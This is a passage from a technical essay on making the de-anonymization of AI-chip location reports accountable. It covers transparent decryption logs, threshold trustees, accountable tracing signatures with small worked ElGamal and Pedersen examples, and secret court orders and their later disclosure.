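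In the model, a user creates a secret, encrypts it, sends it out, and privately gives a monitor both the secret and the encrypted message. Once the secret appears in public, the monitor sends the trustee a new random number and gets back a signature on that number and the stored tree head *h*. ProVerif shows that a valid inclusion proof for the encrypted message must exist under *h*. Because the random number is new, the trustee must have signed after the secret became public. By then the trustee had already decrypted the message, which it can do only by accepting a log that contains the message.

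#### From one trustee to three of five

The model leaves out threshold decryption, so each trustee can decrypt alone. The argument still holds when decryption takes three of five trustees, but the operator has more to check. Suppose two trustees are dishonest and decrypt without checking any log. They still need one honest trustee's machine, so the log keeper creates a private branch containing the request and shows it only to that machine. The other two honest machines still hold tree heads from the public log, so an operator who checks only those two will find nothing wrong.

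If *c* trustees are dishonest, an opening requires at least 3 − *c* honest machines. The operator has to hear from 3 + *c* trustees to be sure that at least one of those machines is among them. That means three if all trustees are honest, four if one is dishonest, and all five if two are. If three are dishonest, even answers from all five are not enough. The operator also needs a consistency proof that connects each signed tree head to the public log.

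Chips also differ from the model in what the encryption hides. In the model, it hides a new random value that nobody could learn except by decryption. The manufacturer and the operator both have a chip's number on file, so the encryption hides only which report belongs to which chip. An investigator can sometimes work that out without decrypting anything.

#### When the operator can't read the log

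The proof shows that evidence of an opening exists, but the log keeper can still refuse to hand it over. Cheval and colleagues say that people who can't access the log, or who receive inconsistent data, should assume that someone has decrypted their messages. Ryan says that users who can't reach the log or the device should assume that the accountability agreement has broken down.

For an operator with 5,000 chips, the stricter rule would mean treating every report as opened whenever a server fails. That is safe but usually wrong, because the trustees open so few reports. A sensible operator would first try a mirror of the log and ask other operators whether they have access. If the other 199 can read the log, the refusal looks deliberate. A refusal also leaves no signed evidence, so it helps to have a witness or another operator try to read the log at the same time. The rules could set a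 deadline, perhaps 24 hours, after which the trustees must stop all openings until access returns.

### Five ways around the check

Trusted hardware and witnesses protect against different attacks, and a chip system would need both.

| Attack | Does trusted hardware stop it? | Do witnesses stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Three trustees collude | Yes, unless they can break or reprogram their devices | No |
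| Someone copies the key | Only if the copying happens after the key is in the devices | No |
| Someone resets the trustees to an old tree head | Only if the devices can detect old memory | Yes |
| The log keeper shows a log only to the trustees | No | Yes |
| Investigators learn the identity by other means | No | No |

The answers about witnesses assume that the machines themselves require countersignatures from five of the seven witnesses on every tree head, and that fewer than three witnesses are corrupt.

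#### Collusion and copied keys

If the trustees keep their shares in ordinary software, any three of them can ignore both protocols and decrypt whatever they like. Keeping each share in a device that can run only these two protocols prevents this, even if all five trustees want to cheat. The device must also erase its key when anyone installs new firmware, since otherwise three trustees could replace the program. The devices can prove what firmware they run by attestation, as the AI chips do.

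The manufacturer of the devices then becomes the party to worry about. Ryan suggests having an international coalition of companies, each with a reputation to protect, build them. Buying the five devices from five makers in different countries might also work, because an attacker would need secret access to three makers' products.

Hardware protects a key only once the key is inside it. If a contractor generates the opening key on a laptop and divides it into five shares, the contractor can keep a copy. The five devices should instead generate their shares jointly, so that the whole key never exists in one place. A thief would then have to extract shares from three devices. This is difficult but conceivable, because researchers have broken into the secure areas of processors through software flaws, deliberately induced faults and physical side effects such as power use.

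*Accountable Decryption made Formal and Practical* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called Portex, designed with such break-ins in mind. The trustee's hardware holds only part of each decryption key, and the person who decrypts holds the rest. Inspectors pose as ordinary users to test whether the trustee still works as it should. Portex also ties each key to a random number that only the requester knows, so a second key for the same message that lacks this number is evidence that the trustee made it secretly. However, someone has to find the second key, and a person who secretly opens chip reports has no reason to reveal it.

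Decoys might work better for chips. An auditor could register a few chips to shell companies that have no other business and let the chips report from a forbidden country. If investigators contact one of these companies and can't produce a logged request for its chip, they have probably opened a report outside the log. Replacing the opening key every year and destroying the old one would also limit the damage from a copied key, which would open only the reports made under it.

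#### Resets and private logs

The scheme depends on the trustees' machines never reverting to an older stored tree head. Suppose technicians at three trustees save their machines' memory when the log has 300 entries. The log keeper makes a private branch with a secret request as entry 301, and the three machines accept it and decrypt. The technicians then restore the saved memory. The machines follow the public log again and will sign its tree heads for any operator who asks. The ProVerif result doesn't cover this attack, because the attacker in the model can't access the trustees' memory.

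Some secure chips have a counter that can only go up, which a machine can use to recognise an old copy of its memory. With witnesses, a reset doesn't help the attacker, because the log keeper can't get enough countersignatures for the private branch. Witnesses seem the more reliable defence, since they work even if a trustee's storage is badly designed.

The rule against going back also creates a risk. If the log keeper's disk fails after the machines have accepted entry 301, and no copy survives, the log keeper can't prove that any later log extends the one the machines accepted. The machines will then refuse every request until staff reset them by hand, and an attacker would want to exploit that reset procedure. Mirrors should therefore copy each entry before the machines receive it.

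A log keeper can also maintain a private log for the trustees from the first day, without any resets. Even perfect hardware doesn't prevent this, because the devices would correctly check the wrong log. Ryan considers gossip insufficient here because the device can't reliably take part in it, and added the signing protocol to address this problem. The fresh value could combine random numbers from the operators, or it could be the date together with the day's closing figure from a stock exchange. One published signature a day from each trustee would then serve all 200 operators. However, the operators would discover the fraud only after the opening, whereas countersignatures prevent it.

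#### Identities from other sources

A customs record, an informant, or a report's internet address or location may identify a chip without any decryption. The log will correctly have no entry in these cases, but this gives dishonest officials an excuse for an unlogged decryption. If investigators arrive with the right chip number and no log entry, they can claim they had a tip-off, and the operator can't use the log to prove otherwise.

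### Replacing the trustees with a blockchain

*Auditable Credential Anonymity Revocation Based on Privacy-Preserving Smart Contracts* (Li, Galindo and Wang, 2019) describes a system in which the opening key is held by a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The contract runs inside secure hardware on the blockchain's computers and generates the key there, so no person holds it. To identify the owner of an anonymous credential, an official calls the contract over an encrypted channel. Everyone can see that the official made a call, but only the official can read its input and output. An inspector scans the chain for suspicious patterns of calls.

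This would suit sealed orders well, because the public could count the openings without learning which chips they concerned. It works only if the platform waits for the chain to confirm the call before releasing the answer. The main weakness is that nobody can refuse a request. The paper presents this as an advantage, since a human judge may be offline or corrupt, while the contract always answers. For chips, however, an official with a stolen login could open reports until an inspector noticed the extra calls. The contract would need a rule to answer only requests signed by a judge.

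In *VeilAudit* (Qiao, Dong and Gondal, 2025), a committee decides whether to identify users who make anonymous payments from one blockchain to another. Each payment carries the user's long-term public key, encrypted so that a set number of committee members must cooperate to reveal it. An auditor submits a case number and evidence, and the members vote. If enough approve, the system records who approved and when, the members decrypt the key, and the audit chain publishes the case number and key in an "IdentityRevealed" event.

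VeilAudit's security analysis shows that enough members together can decrypt and that fewer can't, but it doesn't show that they have to use the chain to do so. They could combine their shares by e-mail and leave no record on the chain. VeilAudit therefore has the same gap as an ordinary log whose trustees aren't required to check it. Publishing the revealed key immediately would also spoil a secret investigation.

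VeilAudit also gives its auditors a special key that lets them test whether two payments came from the same user without learning who it is. They can do this offline and without asking the committee, at 24 to 39 million comparisons a second in the experiments. If chip reports could be linked in the same way, an auditor could follow one chip's location from day to day without creating an entry in the log of openings.

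Checking every report on a blockchain would also be expensive. At the prices Qiao and colleagues assume, VeilAudit adds at least $3.09 to the cost of a transaction, mostly for verifying zero-knowledge proofs. For 365 million chip reports a year, that is more than $1.1 billion. A chip system that used a blockchain should put only the 480 openings on it and let ordinary servers check the reports.

### Where only the law restrains the authority

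Many systems that can identify anonymous users have no technical check on the authority that identifies them. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which China built for AI agents (programs that act on a person's behalf) and planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026. The researchers come from institutions that built and run the system, and they are unusually open about its limits.

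The system divides the information between two government bodies. The Ministry of Public Security knows which person belongs to a reference number, and the State Information Center knows which agents belong to that number. To identify the person behind an agent, a legal authority must first compel the Center to disclose the reference number and then compel the ministry to disclose whose number it is. Neither body can identify the person alone, which protects people against a data breach or a dishonest employee at either one. The businesses that deal with an agent never learn whose it is.

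The system doesn't protect people against the state, which can compel both bodies. He and colleagues call the restraint "policy-conditional, not technically enforced", because no machine would reject an improper request. Each body may keep a log of its own step, but no overseer can currently combine the two logs to reconstruct a case. The system also doesn't notify the person identified. The paper expressly withdraws any claim that every identification is auditable.

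He and colleagues argue that compelling two agencies leaves two paper trails, while a purely cryptographic split may leave none. This is true of a threshold scheme without a log, such as five trustees who can decrypt by private agreement, but not of transparent decryption, where the machines can't produce a result until the log entry exists. The Chinese paper trails are kept inside the government, and an agency that wants to hide a request can leave it out of its own log.

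He and colleagues concede that a threshold scheme would resist abuse better, but they chose the two-agency split because the national identity service already worked that way, and a threshold scheme would have required rebuilding it. A chip system doesn't yet have this constraint, since nobody has built its opening authority. He and colleagues' other objection, that the state would probably appoint the trustees anyway, does apply to chips. If one government can give orders to three of the five trustees, splitting the key achieves little, and the protection comes from the devices and from foreign witnesses.

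They also see a conflict between privacy and auditing, because an overseer with access to both logs could identify people. A partial solution might be to give each case a random number and have both agencies publish it. An auditor could then check that every step at one agency had a matching step at the other, without identifying the agent or the person.

Research designs, too, still often assume that the opener is honest. *Lacan* (Takada, Yoshinaka and colleagues, 2026) lets a "verifier" trace abusive messages through an anonymous network, and its security model assumes that the verifier is trusted.

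### Emergencies and the cost of delay

In an emergency, an investigator should be able to make a request before getting an order, but not without a log entry. Investigators will ask to skip the entry too, but adding one takes far less time than getting an order, so it rarely delays them. The machines would accept a request marked as urgent, and the investigator would have to add the order in a second entry within, say, 72 hours.

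The machines can enforce part of this rule. They could count the urgent requests that still lack an order and refuse a fourth while three are outstanding. To clear one, the investigator would submit a logged entry with the judge's signature. An official who invented emergencies could open three reports before the machines refused more, which would harm three operators but fall far short of mass surveillance.

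A lawyer at each trustee could read the order before the machine runs, and might notice if it covers far too many reports. This review could add hours or days, but the delay hardly matters in ordinary cases, since each chip reports only once a day and its last known location may already be almost 24 hours old. In urgent cases, the machines could run immediately and the lawyers could read the papers afterwards.

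A breakdown is harder to deal with, because nobody can open anything without the log. Suppose every machine works 99% of the time and failures are independent. Fewer than three of the five trustees would be available for about five minutes a year, and fewer than five of the seven witnesses for about 18 minutes. A log keeper with one server would be down for 88 hours a year. A standby server would remove most of this delay. If it missed the latest entry and accidentally started a conflicting branch, honest witnesses would refuse to sign it.

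Some officials would still want to keep a spare opening key in a safe. Such a key would bypass the log, so it's better not to have one. If a government insisted, it could split the key among several countries, store the pieces in tamper-evident bags, and let auditors inspect the bags. Auditors who found torn bags would know that someone may have used the key, but not which of the year's 365 million reports it had opened.

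## Proving to a chip's operator whether it was identified

An operator can learn from a log of sealed requests that investigators have identified somebody's chip, but not whose. *Accountable Metadata-Hiding Escrow* (Kohlweiss and Miers, 2015) proposes a kind of group signature, called an *accountable tracing signature*, that lets each member find out whether it was theirs. At the start of each period, the authority decides which members it will be able to trace by opening their signatures. Members can't see this decision during the period, but afterwards the authority has to prove to each member whether they were traceable.

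The design relies on suspects to keep using the system, so that the authority can start tracing them at their next contact. It does not stop an authority from tracing people without cause. Kohlweiss and Miers expect the risk of detection to deter mass surveillance, but no cryptographic proof can show that it will.

### From enrolment to accounting

The scheme has two public keys. The trustees share the secret that belongs to the *tracing key*. Nobody knows the secret for the *null key*, so nobody can decrypt what a chip encrypts under it. A report then goes through five steps:

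1. *Enroll.* Each chip needs a new certificate for the period. The authority picks the tracing key or the null key, disguises it with a fresh random number, and signs the disguised key together with the chip's own public key and the period. It sends this certificate to the chip and keeps the random number.
2. *Sign.* The chip encrypts its identity under the disguised key and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that the key comes from a valid certificate. The chip also encrypts a signature that only it can make.
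3. *Open.* The trustees try to decrypt the report. If the chip is traced, they recover its identity and its signature. Otherwise they get a meaningless number.
4. *Judge.* Anyone can check the recovered signature, which the authority can't forge, against the report.
5. *Account.* After the period, the authority tells the operator which key it picked and reveals the random number. The operator disguises that key again with the same number and compares the result with the certificate.

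The authority signs the disguised key, so a chip can't give itself an untraceable one. The signature also protects the operator. *Accountable Tracing Signatures from Lattices* (Ling, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) points out that without the signature, the authority could reveal a false random number and accuse the operator of swapping the key.

### How the disguise works

The disguise uses *key-oblivious encryption*, in which many public keys share one secret key and anyone can make a new public key from an old one. Without the secret key or the random numbers used to make the new keys, nobody can tell which public keys share a secret key.

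Kohlweiss and Miers build it from ElGamal encryption. A public key is a pair (*g*^*r*, *g*^(γ*r*)), where *g* is a fixed public value, γ is the secret key and *r* is random. To randomize the key, the authority picks a new random number *w* and raises both parts to the power *w*, which gives (*g*^(*rw*), *g*^(γ*rw*)). The second part is still the first part raised to γ, so the same secret key works for decryption. To encrypt its number *M* under a key (*A*, *B*), a chip picks a random *s* and sends (*A*^*s*, *B*^*s* × *M*). To decrypt, the trustees raise the first value to γ and divide the second value by the result, which gives *M*.

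A small example using remainders after division by 23 shows the process. Let *g* = 2, whose powers repeat after eleven steps. If the tracing secret is 3, the tracing key is (2, 8), because 2³ = 8. If the null secret is 7, the null key is (2, 13), because 2⁷ = 128 leaves remainder 13. The authority picks *w* = 5 for a chip.

| | Traced | Untraced |
|---|---|---|
| Key in the chip's certificate | (9, 16) | (9, 4) |
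| Chip number 6, encrypted with *s* = 2 | (12, 18) | (12, 4) |
| Result when the trustees decrypt with 3 | 6, the right number | 9, which is meaningless |

The chip's key is either (9, 16) or (9, 4). To find out which kind of key it has, the chip would have to determine whether the second number is the first number cubed. It could try every power with numbers this small, but with numbers of about 256 bits this is the decisional Diffie–Hellman problem, which cryptographers assume no ordinary computer can solve.

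Suppose the authority traced the chip, so that the certificate contains (9, 16), and later claims that it didn't. To support that claim, it has to produce a power that turns the null key (2, 13) into (9, 16). Only the fifth power turns 2 into 9, and 13⁵ leaves remainder 4, not 16. No amount of computing power would help the authority, because raising both parts of a key to the same power doesn't change the secret that links them, which is either 3 or 7. The certificate therefore works as a commitment to the authority's choice, and the random number opens it.

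All of this depends on nobody knowing the null key's secret. If the authority knew that the secret was 7, it could give every chip a null key, truthfully prove that it had done so, and still read everything. Kohlweiss and Miers therefore require the null key to be generated so that no party knows its secret. One way would be to derive the key's second part by hashing a published sentence.

### Two promises that ordinary group signatures don't make

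*Anonymity with accountability* means that a member stays anonymous even from a corrupt authority, provided the authority can account for that member as untraced. In the formal test, an adversary plays the authority and picks every key except the shared public parameters, which include the null key. It submits two certificates with random numbers that pass the Account check as untraced. It then receives a signature made with one of the certificates and guesses which one was used. The scheme passes if no efficient adversary can guess noticeably better than chance, meaning that 2 × Pr[correct guess] − 1 is negligible.

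*Trace-obliviousness* means that members can't tell whether the authority is tracing them. In the test for this property, the adversary acts as the members. The authority tosses a coin to decide whether to enroll a set of them as all traced or all untraced, and the adversary, who sees all their certificates, has to guess which. The adversary may also enroll other members and have their signatures opened, but signatures from the members in question can't be opened, since the outcome would reveal the answer. For chips, this means the secrecy lasts only until investigators visibly act on a report, because an operator who is searched the day after its chip reported from the wrong country can infer that the chip was traced.

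### A million chips, 150 of them traced

If the authority traces all 150 chips in the same period, it must provide 999,850 proofs of non-tracing and 150 admissions of tracing. Each proof is a random number of about 32 bytes, so the proofs total about 32 MB. An operator with 5,000 chips receives 160 KB and can check it on a laptop in seconds.

Even if all five trustees collude, they can open only the 4,500 reports that the 150 chips send in a 30-day period. With an ordinary group signature, they could open all 30 million. However, accounting shows only which chips the trustees *could* identify. An operator whose chip was traced still needs the log to learn whether anyone opened a report, which report it was, and under what order, because it can't learn this from the random number.

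If the authority sends out 999,850 proofs but withholds the rest because the orders for those chips are sealed, the operators without proofs can infer that their chips were traced. The authority could also withhold the proofs for 4,850 untraced chips as cover. An operator with a missing proof would then know that there was a 3% chance its chip had been traced, compared with a normal rate of one in 6,700, which would probably be enough to alert a smuggler. It is safer to release all the proofs for a period on the same day, after the last seal has ended, although one long investigation would then keep 200 operators waiting.

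#### Suspects first, reports second

For export control, the more basic problem is that the authority must choose which chips to trace before they send their reports. Ling and colleagues illustrate accountable tracing with a building where the police want to know whether certain suspects have come in. The police name the suspects in advance, the authority makes only them traceable, and everyone else can enter anonymously. But a smuggling case will often start with an anonymous report from a forbidden country and no suspect. Unless the authority was already tracing the chip that sent the report, it can never identify that chip. The authority could avoid this by tracing all million chips, but the scheme would then offer no more anonymity than an ordinary group signature and would be more complicated to run.

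*Message-dependent opening*, an older idea, may fit these cases better. In it, a second authority decides which messages the opener may open. Ling and colleagues object that the opener can then identify everyone who signed an approved message, including innocent people. This matters less if the message is "outside the licensed countries", since investigators have a fair reason to look into almost any chip that signs it. They also object that the two authorities can collude to open everything, which applies to chips as much as to people.

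Accountable tracing also works poorly with transparent decryption. Nothing marks a traced chip's reports, so to find them the trustees have to try decrypting every report, a million a day. If each attempt needs a log entry, the log grows by 1,000,000 entries a day instead of 1.3. Investigators could reduce the number of attempts by trying only reports from a suspicious region, which they can pick out because the location isn't encrypted.

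### Why the past stays closed

The basic scheme can trace only the reports a chip sends after it receives a tracing certificate. If a chip was untraced in March, it encrypted its identity under a disguised null key, so a tracing certificate issued in April doesn't make its March reports traceable. Kohlweiss and Miers compare this to placing a GPS tracker on a car. Tracing also can't begin until the chip next renews its certificate. A smuggled chip that never renews can't be traced, though its failure to renew would itself be informative.

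They also sketch a variant that can open past reports. In this variant, the secret behind each chip's key is split between the chip and the authority, and neither half decrypts anything alone. It works roughly like this:

1. When the chip renews its certificate, it gives the authority a copy of its half, encrypted so that only the chip can decrypt it.
2. At the next renewal, the authority sends the chip a blinded ciphertext, and the chip decrypts it without being able to see what is inside. The chip also proves that it decrypted correctly.
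3. Normally the ciphertext is a dummy. Under an order, it is the stored copy of the chip's half. The authority removes the blinding, combines the two halves, and can open every report that the chip sent under that key.
4. Later the authority reveals the random numbers it used for blinding, and the operator can see whether the ciphertext was a dummy.

The chip must never hold the whole secret. If it did, it could encrypt a test message under its new key and try to decrypt the result. If decryption failed, that would reveal that the authority had replaced the key.

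The drawback is that past reports can now be traced, though not in secret. Searching is also slow, because each chip has its own key and the authority has to try every key on every report. For 150 chips and 30 million reports, that is 4.5 billion attempts, or 52 days at an assumed thousand attempts a second. Kohlweiss and Miers formally analyse only the forward-tracing scheme, so the backward variant needs more work before anyone relies on it. It also doesn't solve the smuggling problem, since investigators still have to know which chip to query.

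### If the authority refuses to account

The authority can't lie in its account, but it can decline to give one. The operator then holds a signed certificate showing that the authority made a choice, but can't work out what the choice was. The sensible rule is to treat a chip with no account as traced, just as an operator should suspect tracing when it can't read a log. A false alarm is less likely with a missing account than with an unreadable log, because the proof is due by a known date.

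An agency might also say that it has lost the random numbers. To prevent this excuse, the authority could derive them all from one master value and deposit a copy with the court. If the agency refused to account, the court could do it instead. Even before the seals ended, a court with copies of the certificates could recompute all million keys within minutes and check that the authority had traced the 150 chips named in orders and no others. If the authority had used some other random number to hide a tracing, the certificate would match neither key. The published scheme doesn't include this deposit, but it seems easy to add, and it would let the court catch an unlawful tracing while it was still going on.

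Without something like this, operators find out too late. A corrupt authority could trace every chip for a month, and the trustees could open all 30 million reports before the accounts were due. Kohlweiss and Miers acknowledge this problem and advise against such a system where security is the main goal, unless the alternative is an unaccountable key or no encryption at all.

### Later versions

Kohlweiss and Miers estimated that one signature would take 11 to 45 KB and called their scheme "mostly of theoretical interest". Signatures of that size are large for e-mail, but a chip sends only one report a day. Even at 45 KB each, a year's reports from the whole fleet would take up about 16 TB, an ordinary amount of storage.

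Quantum computers are a bigger worry because a large one could compute the secret behind any ElGamal public key, including the null key, whose secret nobody was supposed to have. Anyone who had stored the reports could then identify every chip in them, whether or not it had been traced.

Ling and colleagues used lattices to build the first version meant to resist this. Their public key is a pair (*a*, *a* × *s* + *e*), in which *s* is the secret and *e* is a small random error. To randomize the key, the authority multiplies both parts by a small random value and adds fresh errors. The errors grow with every operation, so the parameters have to be chosen so that decryption still works. Signature size doesn't depend on the number of members, but accountability makes signatures considerably longer than in a comparable lattice scheme without it. They describe the scheme as "still far from being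 practical". It also leaves out the time periods, which a chip system would have to add back.

*Traceable Signatures from Lattices* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives a quantum-resistant construction of traceable signatures, an older tool. The authority can release a trapdoor for one suspect, which the police can use to pick out that suspect's signatures. This would prevent the police from identifying innocent signers, but, as Ling and colleagues note, the authority can still identify every signer undetected.

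Other researchers applied tracing to digital payments. Miers wrote *Accountable Privacy for Decentralized Anonymous Payments* with Garman and Green. In their scheme, the authority can mark a coin. According to *Track me if you can* (Amores-Sesar, Cachin and colleagues, 2026), the mark then passes to every coin descended from it until a regulated institution clears it. Amores-Sesar and colleagues want traces that expire on their own. In their scheme, the authority publishes one encrypted tag per user in each period. The tag contains an identifier for a suspect and zero for most users, and only the authority can tell which. Each payment weakens the tag, and after a fixed number of payments even the authority can't read it. Their laptop prototype allows ten steps and traces 28 identifiers in 1.33 seconds.

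A chip system could use tags that expire after, say, ten daily reports. This would limit how many reports each trace covers, whereas accountable tracing makes the authority disclose the trace. The tags would not by themselves limit how many chips the authority could mark, because several chips can share one identifier.

### Looking oneself up in a log

In VAMS, the log that Hicks and colleagues designed for phone and medical records, people compute the labels of their own entries and look them up, rather than each receiving a proof from the authority.

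Each label comes from two private identifiers and a counter. The requester knows the person by one number, *a*, and the company holding the data knows them by another, *b*. The person knows both. To log the *n*th request, the requester derives a strong key from *a* and uses it to encrypt *b* and *n* together with AES, a standard cipher. The result is the label. The person computes the labels for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stops at the first one that isn't in the log. If labels 1 and 2 are in the log and label 3 isn't, there have been two requests.

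To an outsider, the labels look like unrelated random strings. Even someone who knows *a* has to guess *b*, which is infeasible if *b* is long and random.

A dishonest log server might falsely report that it has no entry under label 2. The Trillian prototype prevents this with a tree that has a place for each of the 2^256 possible labels, almost all of them empty. The server has to prove that the place for label 2 is empty, which it can't do if there is an entry. The blockchain prototype, built on Hyperledger Fabric, has no such proof, so a suspicious user would have to replay the whole chain to check.

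Hicks and colleagues measured both on small rented servers with two virtual processors each. The table's last row applies their lookup times to an operator that checks one label per chip.

| | Trillian | Hyperledger Fabric |
|---|---|---|
| Look up one label | 14 ms | 66 ms |
| Write one entry | 35 ms | 65 ms |
| Maximum load | 102 requests a second | 40 requests a second |
| 5,000 chips, one after another | 70 seconds | 5.5 minutes |

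Both are far faster than necessary. British authorities made about 750,000 requests for communications data a year, which Hicks and colleagues calculate is one every nine seconds of working time. A chip log with 480 entries a year is so small that operators should download all of it and search for their labels on their own computers instead of querying the server. This is also more private, because if one operator queries labels 1, 2 and 3, whoever runs the server can guess that the labels belong together.

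The method needs one change for chips. A police officer who requests phone records normally knows whose they are and can compute the label beforehand, but an investigator with an anonymous report learns which chip sent it only after the trustees have decrypted it. The label therefore has to go into a second entry, which the investigator has little reason to write once they know the chip's identity. The trustees' machines could refuse further requests from anyone with an overdue label. They wouldn't detect a false label, so the court should check each label against the chip's identity.

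The second entry solves the secrecy problem, since the investigator can wait to publish it until the seal ends. The operator then finds an entry for an actual opening, with its date and order, which accountable tracing doesn't provide. But finding no entry is reassuring only if every opening reaches the log, whereas a proof of non-tracing holds even if all five trustees are corrupt.

### Notice to the operator

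An operator should be told when its chip has been identified, without having to check for itself. A university with 40 chips may never run the software to check, and the bills before Congress don't require anyone to notify it. Kohlweiss and Miers observe that in most ordinary criminal cases a search becomes known anyway when prosecutors use the results in court, so a duty to disclose it hinders investigators little. Disclosure is harder when an order requires secrecy as well as access. Notice also matters when the suspicion turns out to be wrong, because no trial will follow and the operator may otherwise never learn of the search.

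The court that approved the order seems the best choice to send the letters. Investigators have a reason not to send them, and the trustees don't normally know which chip they helped to identify. The court already has the order and the random numbers used in the log's commitments. Within a few days of the opening, investigators would need to tell the court which chip they found. With 150 chips a year, the court would send at most 150 letters, or fewer if one letter covers several chips from the same operator.

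The order should set a date for the notice, perhaps six months after the opening, so that secrecy ends unless somebody acts to extend it. An investigator who needs more time would have to persuade a judge again, and the extension would get its own log entry. If the system also uses accountable tracing, the notices have to go out no later than the proofs, since an operator would learn of the tracing from its proof anyway.

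It isn't always obvious who should get the letter, because a chip found in a forbidden country may have been stolen or resold twice. The operator on record should get the letter in any case, since investigators may now suspect that operator of smuggling. If someone else has since bought the chip lawfully, that buyer also has an interest in knowing that it was identified.

A bare statement that "your chip was identified" would give the operator little to contest. The letter should include the order, the opened reports, the signed request, the log entries with their inclusion proofs, and the random numbers that connect them. The operator can then raise several kinds of objection:

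- The report didn't come from its chip. The operator can run the Judge check itself. If the signature is valid, the remaining explanation is that someone extracted the chip's key.
- The trustees opened the report before the request was in the log, or before a judge had signed the order in a case that wasn't urgent.
- The order covered one report and the trustees opened five. The average is 3.2 reports per chip, so a long list needs a reason.
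- The stated suspicion was false.

The signed request matters most for this last objection because it shows who stated the suspicion. The operator may have shipping papers showing that the chip was in Singapore for a licensed repair.

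## Committing to secret orders and disclosing them later

An operator can contest an order only after the court discloses it, and American courts have a poor record of disclosing secret surveillance orders. Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge in Houston, reported in *Gagged, Sealed & Delivered* (2012) that between 1995 and 2007 the magistrate judges in his division issued 3,886 electronic surveillance orders that were to stay secret "until further order of the court". Of these, 99.8% were still secret in 2008.

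The orders stayed secret mostly because the judges forgot about them. The judges set no end date for the *seal*, the period during which an order stays secret, and nobody had a reason to bring the file back to them once an investigation closed. Smith estimated that federal magistrate judges issued more than 30,000 such orders in 2006. People who were never charged would never learn that the government had read their records.

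Hardly anyone appeals these orders either, because the target doesn't know about them and the phone company has little to gain from a fight. If a judge refuses an order, the government can wait for a more receptive judge rather than appeal and risk a bad precedent. Appeals would also be rare for orders to de-anonymize chips, because the operator wouldn't know about them and the trustees would have no stake in the outcome.

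Smith ruled in *In Re Sealing & Non-Disclosure of Pen/Trap/2703(D) Orders* (2008) that the law requires a fixed end date for such seals. He then began sealing orders for 180 days, with extensions for good cause. According to the blog Grits for Breakfast (2013), he found that very few orders, if any, needed secrecy for more than a year.

He also proposed a public cover sheet for each sealed order. A prosecutor would fill in one page with eight facts, such as the agency, the type of crime and the length of the seal. The public would then know that the order existed and when to ask for it. But the cover sheet doesn't commit the court to the text of the order, so a clerk could swap the order for a better one before disclosing it, and the cover sheet would still match.

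### Hiding and binding

A court commits to the text of a secret order by publishing a short value *c* on the day it issues the order, and it discloses the order itself later. The commitment is *hiding* if *c* reveals nothing about the order, and *binding* if the court can't produce a different order that matches the same *c*.

The simplest commitment is a hash, *c* = H(order, *r*), where *r* is a random 256-bit number. To disclose the order, the court publishes it with *r*, and anyone can recompute the hash. As with the report hashes in the log, the random number prevents guessing. Court orders follow templates, so without *r* a smuggler who knew the wording could try all million chip numbers. The commitment is binding because nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

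The other common version is the Pedersen commitment, *C* = *g*^*m* × *h*^*r*, where *g* and *h* are fixed public values, *m* is a number that stands for the order (in practice its hash), and *r* is again random. A small example uses remainders after division by 23, with *g* = 2 and *h* = 3, whose powers both repeat after eleven steps. There are eleven possible orders, numbered 0 to 10. To commit to order 5, the court picks *r* = 4. Since 2⁵ leaves remainder 9 and 3⁴ leaves remainder 12, *C* is the remainder of 9 × 12 = 108, which is 16.

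The court publishes 16. Readers can't work back from it to order 5, because each of the eleven orders fits 16 with exactly one value of *r*:

| Order *m* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* that gives 16 | 6 | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 |

The court picked *r* at random, so all eleven columns are equally likely. Even a reader with unlimited computing power learns nothing, which makes the commitment *perfectly hiding*.

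But a court that can fill in this table can also cheat, by claiming that it had committed to order 6 and producing *r* = 8 as evidence. To calculate this *r*, it has to know that 3 is the eighth power of 2 in this arithmetic. Finding such an exponent is the discrete logarithm problem, which is easy with numbers this small but infeasible for ordinary computers with numbers of the usual size. The court must not choose *h* itself, since it could then pick one whose exponent it knows. Hashing a published sentence to get *h* avoids this, as with the null key in accountable tracing.

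#### If discrete logarithms become easy

A large quantum computer, or a mathematical advance, could make discrete logarithms easy to compute. Old Pedersen commitments would remain perfectly hiding, but they would no longer be binding, so a court could open any of them to any order it liked. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but it names no algorithms.

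Grin's *Switch Commitments*, part of the documentation for a privacy-oriented cryptocurrency, argues that if a commitment fails, it should stop being binding but keep its contents hidden, because a payment has to stay private forever but only has to be binding when it is made. This doesn't apply to sealed orders, because a court needs the commitment to be binding on the day of disclosure. If a court commits to an order in 2027, discrete logarithms become feasible to compute in 2029, and the seal ends in 2030, the operator has no reason to believe that the text it receives is the original order.

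No commitment can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. If *C* fits several orders, a court with unlimited computing power can find a second one, and if it fits only one, a reader with unlimited computing power can find that order. The hash version seems better for chips because the court would disclose most orders within a year or so, which makes perfect hiding less valuable, and because SHA-256 doesn't depend on discrete logarithms. A court that expects to keep some orders secret for decades might prefer Pedersen's version.

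### What AUDIT puts on the ledger

Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, developed Smith's cover sheet into a cryptographic system called AUDIT. It deals with orders that make technology companies hand over customers' data. Each of the three parties posts to an append-only public ledger:

1. The judge issues an order and posts a commitment to it, along with as much of the cover sheet as the court is willing to publish. The end date of the seal is compulsory.
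2. The agency sends its request to the company. It posts a commitment to the request and a zero-knowledge argument that the request agrees with a judge's order. (An *argument* is a proof that nobody with realistic computing power can fake.)
3. The company checks the judge's signature and the agency's commitment. If both are good, it hands over the data and posts a commitment to them, with an argument that they stay within the order.

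Frankle and colleagues assume that judges follow the protocol but may forget to unseal orders, and that agencies and companies may cheat. They cite a Brooklyn prosecutor who was arrested in 2016 and accused of forging judges' signatures for about a year to eavesdrop on a love interest. Under AUDIT, a forged order would have no matching commitment from a judge, so the prosecutor could not have made a valid argument in step 2.

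They implemented three kinds of argument:

- *Knowledge.* The party that posted a commitment knows the document and the random number behind it, and could therefore open it. This rules out posting a meaningless string.
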